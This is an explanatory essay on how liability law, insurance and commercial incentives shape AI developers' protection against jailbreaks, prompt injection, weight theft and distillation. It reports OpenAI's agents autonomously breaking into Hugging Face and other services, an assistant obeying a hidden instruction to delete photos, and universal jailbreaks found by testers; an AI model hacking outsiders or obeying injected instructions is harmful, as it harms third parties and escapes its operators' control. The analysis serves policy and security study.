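Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually count a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injury the tiger causes, whatever precautions he took. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that results from a defect in its product. The victim has to prove the defect but not carelessness. If the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

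Suppose jailbreaks of a hosted model would do $50 million of harm a year to outsiders, and better filters costing $10 million would cut this to $20 million. The developer buys the filters under either negligence or strict liability. Outsiders bear the remaining $20 million under negligence, because a careful developer owes them nothing, while the developer pays it under strict liability.

This matters if the model earns only $25 million a year before these costs. Under negligence, the developer makes $15 million, so it keeps offering the model even though the filters and the remaining harm together cost $5 million more than the model earns. Under strict liability, the developer would lose that $5 million, so it withdraws the model. But withdrawal would be a mistake if customers valued the model at more than $5 million above what they paid for it.

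| Rule | What the victim must prove | What it leads a firm to do, if it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Harm, and a reasonable precaution that the firm omitted and that would have prevented it | Take the precautions a court would expect |
| Strict liability | Harm, and that the firm's activity caused it | Take every precaution that saves more than it costs, and drop activities whose remaining harm exceeds their profit |
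| Product liability | A defect, harm, and a link between them | Remove the defects a court would recognise |

Under a negligence rule, judges have to know what level of security is reasonable, which is difficult when attackers change their methods every few months. Judges may fall back on what other companies do, and so reinforce the lists of best practices that Grigg distrusts. Strict liability doesn't require judges to decide what is reasonable, but it makes developers pay for attacks that nobody could have stopped.

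### Firms that cannot pay

Liability deters a firm only up to the amount the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed "judgment-proof" parties, which can't pay the full damages they owe. Suppose that spending $1 billion on protecting model weights would cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. That would save society $5 billion in expectation, so the precaution is well worth buying. But a firm worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save the firm at most $0.5 billion in expectation, and the firm declines to buy it. Strict liability would make the precaution worthwhile only for a firm worth at least $100 billion.

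Even $0.5 billion overstates how much liability adds to the firm's incentive to buy the precaution. If the disaster would cost the firm $30 billion in lost business anyway, a court could take only the remaining $20 billion, so liability would add just $0.2 billion.

Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, so the richest developers may be large enough to pass this test. A smaller developer with an equally dangerous model may not be, and a large one could put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell (2005) adds that parties who can't pay in full not only take too little care but also engage in the harmful activity too often, so a poorly funded company may enter a dangerous business that a richer one avoids.

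How much care such a firm omits depends largely on the kind of precaution (Dari Mattiacci 2003). In the example, an emergency plan that would halve the damage to $250 billion would save the firm nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows an exception to the general result: when people are risk-averse, some who couldn't pay in full spend more on care than some who could. A founder whose whole fortune is in his company might behave like this, but shareholders with small stakes in many companies have less reason to.

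A negligence rule can lead a firm to take a precaution that it would not take under strict liability. Suppose the $1 billion precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 2%, and courts would regard it as reasonable care. A firm that takes it escapes liability, which saves an expected $1.5 billion (3% of $50 billion), more than the precaution costs. This incentive works only if the firm knows in advance which precautions will satisfy a court.

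Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, is a smaller example of how a defendant can run out of money. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children harmed or killed themselves after using its chatbots. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform down if no suitable buyer came forward.

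Lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the company would have struggled without them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from the news site 404 Media, it spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. A company that expects to fail anyway has little to fear from a future court judgment, and anyone who wins damages has to compete with its other creditors.

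### How American software makers avoided liability

American software makers have rarely had to pay for insecure products. Most sell their software under licences that disclaim liability for losses or limit it to the price of the product. One builder blamed a software bug for a construction bid that was $1.95 million too low. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court upheld the limit in the licence, so the builder could recover no more than it had paid for the software.

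A licence doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, but they face other obstacles to recovering their losses. American courts generally don't award damages for financial losses unless the victim has a contract with the defendant or also suffered an injury or property damage. This economic-loss rule stops one mistake from producing an endless chain of claims, for instance from the suppliers of a company that had to close for a week. It also bars claims for much of the damage that computer attacks do.

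Vendors are also hard to hold liable because a court may treat the criminal who exploited a flaw, rather than the vendor's carelessness, as the real cause of the harm. This is more likely if the crime was hard to foresee or the vendor had no duty to protect the victim.

The hospital attacked with a jailbroken model would face most of these problems if it sued the developer. It never accepted the developer's terms, but its loss would be mainly financial, and a criminal, not the developer, carried out the attack. If a patient died because the network was down, the economic-loss rule wouldn't apply to his family's claim, but the developer could still blame the criminal.

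These defences sometimes fail. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta Air Lines pursue a claim of gross negligence against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed computers around the world the year before. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law that would stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract and would protect those that followed secure practices. Congress did not pass such a law during Biden's presidency.

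### Objections to making vendors pay

Liability would burden small vendors more than large ones. If legal advice, security reviews and insurance cost $500,000 a year, they add $500 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers and 50 cents for a vendor with a million. Liability could therefore protect dominant companies from new competitors, although a law could reduce this effect by setting lower requirements for small firms whose products can do little damage.

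Volunteers who write open-source software earn no money from it to pay damages, and they might stop publishing if they were held liable. Lawmakers can exempt the volunteers and hold companies responsible for the open-source code they build into commercial products. This works less well for open-weight models, because the publisher may be a rich company while the person who removes the model's safeguards and does harm with it may have no money. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI.

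Kahn also suggests that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for harm caused by its customers' products has a reason to make those products itself, or to sell only to companies it can supervise.

Liability can also make customers careless, as fines can in de Cornière and Taylor's model, but courts can reduce the damages they award to a careless customer. This problem is weaker for hosted AI models, because customers don't have to install the updates themselves.

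Liability might lead a developer to make its model less useful. The developer pays for the harm the model does but doesn't collect the full value of the help it gives, so it may have the model refuse many harmless requests to prevent a few harmful ones. It might also keep fewer records of the model's weaknesses if it expects a court to read them. These risks are reasons to design liability carefully, but they don't show that leaving the losses with third parties is better.

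### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes several of these obstacles for people who suffer certain kinds of harm. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. Each member state must write the directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but a model already on sale can come under the new rules if a later update changes it substantially.

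The directive lets courts treat a product as defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability. If a third party exploits the vulnerability, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. The manufacturer is also liable for failing to supply necessary security updates while it controls the product, but not when the owner neglected to install an update. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, and member states can't cap it.

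Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Such rules could include cybersecurity requirements like those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. This is closer to the American rule for cash machines, though the manufacturer never has to prove from the outset that its product is sound.

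Most of the directive's gaps concern which losses it covers. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction of data that they don't use professionally. The European Union leaves purely financial losses, privacy violations and data leaks to other laws.

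A family whose assistant obeyed a hidden instruction to delete its photographs might therefore have a claim, unless it could restore them from a free backup. If the assistant sent the family's email or savings to a stranger, the directive alone would not entitle the family to compensation. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive would require a company that sells an agent under its own brand to pay for harm to people, but not for lost money.

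Liability for jailbreaks will be harder to settle. The hospital can't claim, because only individuals can, but an injured patient could argue that the model was defective because its safeguards were so easy to defeat. The developer might reply that the criminal used only information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. It would also escape liability if it proved that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. That would be hard to prove if researchers had already published the jailbreak.

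Theft of weights seems to fall largely outside the directive. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market, and according to the preamble this includes a product that someone else took from the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. A developer whose unreleased model is stolen therefore has a strong defence, even if its security was poor. The defence is less clear if the developer was already selling access to the model, but it could argue that it never placed the stolen copy on the market.

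Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A company that publishes model weights to attract paying customers may not qualify for the exemption. Someone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then supplies it commercially legally becomes its manufacturer. This could apply to a business that sells a version without safeguards.

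The directive allows member states to compensate victims through special schemes when the liable company is insolvent, but this doesn't deter the company, so the judgment-proof problem remains.

The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022. It would have made it easier for both people and businesses to prove that a developer's fault had harmed them, so it might have helped the hospital, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act already provided a full rulebook.

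### Lawsuits against AI developers

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, and she declined at that stage to rule that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI later settled. According to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), courts have also refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, which shields American websites from liability for what their users post.

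Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states sued on a single day in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, particularly for children. They also allege that some of its safeguards are easy to circumvent. Courts have yet to decide whether the accusations are true. Suits of this kind penalize a developer for promising more than it delivers, so it can reduce its exposure either by improving its safeguards or by promising less.

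Most of these cases concern harm to the chatbot's own users, with no attacker involved. A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University comes closer to misuse by a third party, because a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The widow replied that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

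If the widow's claim succeeds, it could weaken the argument that a criminal's choice relieves the developer of responsibility. It wouldn't help victims whose losses are purely financial. It also wouldn't necessarily make developers responsible for every jailbreak, because the harm is harder to foresee when a user disguises his purpose.

Liability is a different question when AI agents attack outsiders on their own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and into several other services. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Because OpenAI has no criminal customer to blame, the victims may win without making it any easier for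 victims of a jailbreak to win.

### Proposals to change American law

American lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for AI. In 2025 Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems under federal law. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models, provided the developers publish certain information about those models. Those professionals would remain responsible for their own work.

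Senators from both parties have since pressed for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. The senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. The effect of either idea would depend on details such as whether a developer that took reasonable care would still have to pay.

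In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes applying strict liability to advanced AI. American courts already impose it for activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Porcaro argues that advanced AI likewise creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Courts also usually consider whether an activity is unusual, which is an obstacle because using AI has become very common. They could answer that training and testing the most capable models is still rare.

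This rule might apply even when thieves cause the harm. In 1978 the Alaska Supreme Court held a company strictly liable after thieves broke into its explosives storage site and blew it up to hide their crime. The court found that such a crime was not extraordinary enough to relieve the company of responsibility. Someone harmed by a criminal using stolen model weights could make the same argument, but the harm might occur years later and far from the developer, and the victim would have to prove which model the criminal had used.

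The law professor Gabriel Weil addressed the judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposed punitive damages, meaning damages above the victim's loss, when an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been catastrophic. The firm would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money.

In the earlier example, a $1 billion precaution cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 3% to 2%, but the firm could pay only $50 billion of the damage, leaving $450 billion that no court could collect. Suppose the same weakness causes ten near misses for every disaster. Punitive damages of $45 billion for each near miss would make up the missing $450 billion. The precaution would cut the chance of a near miss from 30% to 20%, saving the firm $4.5 billion in expected punitive damages. It would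 also save the firm $0.5 billion in expected damages from the disaster itself. The total saving of $5 billion equals the precaution's benefit to society and exceeds its $1 billion cost, so the firm would buy it.

But with only five near misses for every disaster, the charge in this example would have to be $90 billion, more than the firm is worth. Judges would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a large error would deter firms too much or too little. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss, so the damages for a near miss that did $10 million of harm would normally be less than $100 million. Firms facing such penalties would have a strong reason to hide near misses. For stolen model weights, there may be few near misses to punish, because a failed theft harms nobody outside the company.

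| Law or proposal | Would it reach a customer's misuse of the model? | Would it reach harm done with stolen weights? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, for injured people and some private losses, if the model counts as defective | Probably not if the model was unreleased; otherwise unclear |
| State suits against OpenAI | Indirectly, by punishing unfounded claims about safety | No; a similar suit could target false claims about weight security |
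| Florida State University suit | Yes, if the widow wins | No |
| Senators' liability proposal | Yes, that is its purpose | Depends on the wording |
| Altman's framework | Mainly aimed at attacks that models carry out on their own | Unclear |
| Strict liability for ultrahazardous AI | Possibly | Possibly, by analogy with stolen explosives |
| Weil's punitive damages | Yes, if a near miss harmed someone who can sue | Rarely, because failed thefts leave no outside victim |

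The leading developers therefore face growing legal pressure over what their chatbots say to users, and some over what users then do to others. They face much less legal pressure to protect their model weights.

### What insurance can add

Lawmakers could require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer pays when the developer can't. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such a requirement tends to improve firms' care if insurers can observe it, and to weaken the incentive to take care if they can't.

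Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of a theft that would do $10 billion of harm, for which it would be liable. A $60 million security measure would cut the chance to 1%. Without insurance, the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so the measure reduces its expected loss by $20 million and isn't worth buying. Now suppose the developer must insure the full $10 billion. A premium equal to the expected loss would be $200 million, or $100 million with the measure. If the insurer can check that the measure works, the developer saves $100 million in premiums by spending $60 million.

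If the insurer can't check whether the developer has adopted the measure, the premium stays the same either way, and the measure saves the developer nothing. The developer would then reject even a $15 million measure with the same effect, which it would have bought without insurance. An insurer can easily verify whether employees need a second proof of identity to log in, but would find it much harder to judge whether a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

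No insurer could cover a $500 billion disaster. American nuclear operators face a similar problem, and federal law makes each of them buy about $500 million of private cover. After a larger accident at any plant, all the operators must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits their liability to about that amount, so the public still bears the risk of anything worse. But the shared fund gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A similar fund for AI developers would give the most careful ones a reason to press the others to improve.

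In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a clause that excludes claims over nearly any use of AI from certain policies. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can cover losses such as house fires because few customers have them at the same time. They worry that AI could cause losses for many policyholders at once, for example through a new attack on a widely used model.

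Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from malfunctioning AI tools in 2025. A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with security tests and a certification standard. Such policies mainly help businesses whose AI products make mistakes. They could improve protection against prompt injection, which insurers can test for. But they give developers little reason to prevent jailbreaks that harm strangers unless courts make developers pay for the harm, because otherwise developers have no loss to insure.

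Experience with cyber insurance is a reason to expect only modest security improvements from insurance. The British think tank RUSI concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021) that cyber insurance had so far done only a limited amount to improve security. Insurers had little data on which measures prevented losses, and an insurer that asked too many questions could lose business to competitors that asked fewer.

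Ransomware then made cyber insurance much more expensive to provide. Around 2021 insurers raised their prices sharply, and many began to refuse companies that didn't require multi-factor authentication. This probably spread some basic protections, but it is harder to say how many breaches it prevented, because companies knew about the same attacks and might have improved their security anyway.

Exclusions for state-backed attacks also limit how much insurance can improve security. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers after the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, disabled its computers in 2017. The insurers argued that their policies excluded acts of war. An American appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and that year Lloyd's began requiring its insurers to explicitly exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks. An insurer that excludes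 such attacks has no financial reason to check whether a developer could withstand one.

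## How well AI developers protect their models now

If developers respond mainly to their own losses, they should protect best against unauthorised distillation and worst against jailbreaks, with theft of model weights in between. Current practice only partly fits this prediction. The comparison is rough because some attacks are much harder to stop than others, so weak protection doesn't always mean little effort.

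### Model weights

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates but not leading state agencies. Its sources were two people who knew the results. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

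Outside assessors can rate a company's security too high or too low, because they don't see all of its defences or all the holes in them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic itself described attacks by sophisticated insiders, and by states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections. It wrote that it was investing heavily to withstand such attacks, but that no leading developer could yet do so. This admission is better evidence than an anonymous source's account, because a company has little to gain from understating its own security.

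There is less evidence about OpenAI. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither fully meets SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had earlier rated the leading developers at roughly that level. CBS News also reported, in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), that researchers from a small Indian security firm broke into OpenAI.

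The exclusion of insiders matters because SL3 is supposed to protect against disloyal employees as well as criminals. In 2025 Anthropic's policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't require any special skill. If the August report uses the term the same way, Anthropic falls short of SL3 by its own account.

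A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls Anthropic described. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and a cap on outgoing data makes such a large file slow to copy. The public version of the report withholds caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell where the weaknesses are, though publishing the caveats would also help attackers.

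Anthropic had also acknowledged errors in its security processes while it was developing Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. It did not think the errors created a significant risk with that model, but it thought more capable models would require greater rigour.

Even this level of security may be an improvement. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI met insiders from leading developers and found security against espionage that The Washington Times (2024) called "pitiful". Gladstone did not use RAND's scale, so nobody can say how much the companies have improved since.

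Anthropic's choice of which attackers to stop fits the prediction. Its protections are designed to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. A corporate spy would give the model to a competitor, which would hurt Anthropic directly, while a foreign intelligence service might use it for cyberattacks that mostly hurt other people. But state agencies are also the hardest attackers to stop, so cost alone could explain the choice. The gap in protection against insiders fits the prediction less well, because an employee could sell the weights to a rival. One likely reason for that gap is that keeping researchers away from the weights slows their work.

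Spending figures would be more direct evidence, but AI developers rarely publish what they spend on security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) says that they are hiring from American intelligence agencies, and that OpenAI is reportedly hiring from the CIA. This suggests that they take state attackers seriously, but it shows little about how much they spend.

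Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the dangers developers describe and what they spend on security. Developers could believe their own warnings and still spend too little, because most of the harm they warn about would fall on other people.

### Unauthorised distillation

Developers have a strong commercial reason to stop distillation, but they have not stopped it. In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. These companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A very heavy user of a flat-rate subscription can cost more to serve than the subscription brings in, so an American developer may lose money on serving the copiers as well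 as on later sales.

The advisory is not reliable in every detail. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mid-2025 or earlier, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025. They also leave out most of the evidence for their conclusions, as intelligence agencies usually do.

Anthropic's main countermeasures predate the advisory. A model's written reasoning is especially useful for training a rival, so since Claude Opus 4 the company has shown customers a summary of it by default. When Claude Fable 5 uses outside tools, it writes short explanations between one tool and the next. Anthropic now also has a smaller model paraphrase most of these before customers see them.

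To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts of real use and measured how much those models improved. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed. This pattern is consistent with Anthropic's commercial incentives, since it earns much of its money from coding, but it may only reflect how much each skill depends on written reasoning. As of mid-July, the newer defence covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described its protection against deliberate evasion as "not yet highly robust".

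The agencies' findings support that caution. The agencies say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The defences may have made the data less valuable, but they didn't stop Moonshot from collecting it.

Distillation is hard to stop partly because a copier can spread the work over many accounts. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the copier gets about 10,000 transcripts and the copier's model clearly improves at coding, cyberattacks or biology. In February, the company reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If 10,000 transcripts were spread over that many accounts, the average would be less than one each. No single account would look unusual, so the developer has to find connections between accounts.

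The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so that the copied data are less useful. But copiers already check answers for signs of such countermeasures. An honest customer whom the developer wrongly suspects has no reason to check and would get worse answers. This would harm the customer but not the developer unless the customer noticed and complained, so a developer might accept more of these mistakes than it should.

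Anthropic expects the incentive to steal a model's weights to grow as developers close the other ways of getting its abilities. A copier who can no longer buy transcripts useful for distillation has more reason to pay a hacker or bribe an employee to steal the weights. A developer that improves its protection against distillation therefore needs to protect its weights better at the same time.

### Safeguards against misuse

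In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published its first general assessment of them, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak overcomes a model's safeguards for a range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't have to start again with each one.

Finding a way past a model's safeguards was becoming much harder in some cases. Between two models released six months apart, the time skilled testers needed to get help with biological misuse rose about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. According to the law firm CMS's summary, the strength of safeguards varied hugely with the developer, the type of request and whether anyone could download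 the weights.

The cost of a successful attack gives a rough way to compare misuse safeguards with weight security. Defeating the safeguards takes several hours of an expert's time, which costs perhaps a few thousand dollars, while an SL3 developer should withstand attempts to steal its weights that cost up to $1 million. By this measure, developers protect their weights far better than they protect the public from misuse, as the prediction implies.

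However, this comparison overstates the support for the prediction. The institute's testers are unusually skilled, and they don't have to fear that the developer will report them to the police. A real attacker may need weeks of help from the model after finding a jailbreak, and the developer can close his account in the meantime. Preventing misuse is also harder than protecting the weights. A developer can deny almost everyone access to its weights, but it sells access to the model, so its safeguards have to deal with millions of strangers every day.

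The fortyfold improvement is harder to reconcile with the prediction. Biological misuse would mostly hurt outsiders, so if only the developer's direct losses mattered, we would expect the least progress here. Developers may care about harm to outsiders, or fear that one disaster would destroy the company or bring in harsh regulation. Government testers have also concentrated on biological weapons, so developers know that the testers will notice neglect.

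Anthropic's limits on access to its models' cyberattack skills are another case of a developer giving up revenue to protect outsiders. Before the general release of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's evaluations showed a large advance in those skills. The company kept Mythos 5 for invited users and sold the same weights to everyone else as Fable 5, with filters that block more requests. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), every case of malicious use from December 2025 to August 2026 involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. The stronger safeguards probably helped, but few people could use Mythos, Fable was on sale for only part of the period, and the company can only count the misuse it detects.

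Safeguards against biological misuse have failed less visibly. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors who rated its models' answers. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this access, and only the outside firms that employed them had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it still held. The search flagged 62 that did not come from authorised testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them.

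The gap probably lasted so long because customers complain when a filter blocks a harmless request, but nobody complains about a missing filter until somebody uses the model to do harm. To find missing filters before then, a developer has to search for them, and it pays for the search while outsiders get most of the benefit.

Progress is also uneven among developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure what companies promise in writing, and companies may do more or less than they promise. A low score is also less worrying if a company's models can do little damage.

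Developers of open-weight models have their best chance to protect them before publication. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on protein models whose developers had left dangerous biological data out of the training data. This worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but someone else could undo it with further training. A developer that wants lasting protection might therefore have to withhold the weights and lose the customers who want to run the model themselves.

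Prompt injection lies between these cases, because it harms the customer, who can switch to another developer. Anthropic argues that large-scale hijacking of its agents is difficult, because anyone who could do it reliably would already have a strong reason to steal computing power, and no large operation of that kind is known. This is some evidence that mass hijacking is difficult, though successful thieves would try to stay unnoticed. It is much weaker evidence that a single attack on one company's data is difficult, since that attack might need to work only once.

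### What safeguards cost

Filters used to take much more computing power to run. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that filters aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons had cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and led it to refuse another 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later the company reported a new version that added only about 1% to the computing power needed to run the model and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

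Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on running its models and receives a billion harmless requests a day. The older filters would cost about $2.4 billion a year and wrongly refuse 3.8 million requests a day. The newer ones would cost about $100 million a year and wrongly refuse 500,000 requests a day. A developer could plausibly argue that customers and competitors left it no choice but to go without the older filters, but that argument is much weaker for the newer ones, at least if the developer has the skill to build them.

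These averages don't show how unevenly refusals are spread across users. A filter for biological weapons will rarely affect people asking for recipes, but it may block a virologist's questions every week. Avoiding such refusals is harder with filters against cyberattacks, because a security engineer defending a network asks many of the same questions as a criminal attacking one. A developer can give verified professionals broader access, but then it has to pay for the checks, and some dishonest people will pass them.

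Monitoring also gives customers less privacy. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a harmful project may consist of requests that each look innocent. It says it has caught attackers who used customers' stolen accounts against those same customers, in several cases only by comparing many requests over time. Some customers had chosen the company's service because it kept none of their data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* predicts that heavily regulated companies may leave, in which case Anthropic would lose revenue by protecting other people.

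### Why protection falls short

Some of the missing protection does not exist yet. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and no developer has shown that it can make a model immune to jailbreaks. Failing to buy protection that nobody can supply isn't underinvestment, but developers may be underinvesting in the research needed to create it.

This explanation doesn't work for SL3, because many of the controls that Anthropic lists, such as hardware security keys and two-person approval, are tools that other industries have used for years. It also doesn't explain why some developers' safeguards are so much weaker than others'. If a leading developer can make a jailbreak take hours to find, a developer whose model can be jailbroken in minutes could do better, unless it lacks the money or expertise.

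No developer has reached SL4. This could be because it is beyond anyone's reach, or because all of them face the same weak incentives. A former member of Anthropic's security team argues in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the problem can be solved with enough work. Some of that work takes years, because even a company that decided today to spend whatever SL4 required would have to rebuild data centres and replace suppliers. A company's current rating therefore partly reflects what it spent two or three years ago.

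Developers might also have reasonably judged that SL4 would cost too much. Rosen says that stronger security would require isolating their systems from outside networks, controlling their suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can access. Mehta (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models.

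Suppose SL4 would delay a new model by one week, and the model would otherwise earn $10 billion in profit over its life. If profits decline as quickly as the revenues Zhang and colleagues measured, the delay would cost the developer about 7% of that profit, or $700 million. Suppose also that SL4 would cut the chance of a theft from 10% to 5%, and that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion. SL4 would then save the developer $250 million in expected losses and everyone else $2.5 billion. The developer would not adopt it, because its own savings are less than the cost of the delay.

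The delay would cost society less than the $700 million it would cost the developer. During the extra week, many customers would buy a rival's model instead, so much of the developer's loss would be the rival's gain. When the developer decides whether to add security, it therefore counts more than the cost to society and ignores most of the benefit. If every leading developer had to take the same measures, none could win customers from the others during the delay, and each would lose less than $700 million. This supports Neuberger's view that developers should have to do more, since a company might accept measures required of all developers that it would refuse to take alone.

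With some other figures, SL4 would not be worth the delay. If outsiders stood to lose only $5 billion, the measures would prevent $500 million of expected losses in total, and whether SL4 was worth the delay would depend on how much of the $700 million went to rivals. The outsiders' loss could well be small if similar models are freely available. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report suggests that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 is already about as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, criminals gain little by stealing Mythos 5. A foreign state may still gain a lot, because a break-in at a leading developer could also give it unpublished research.

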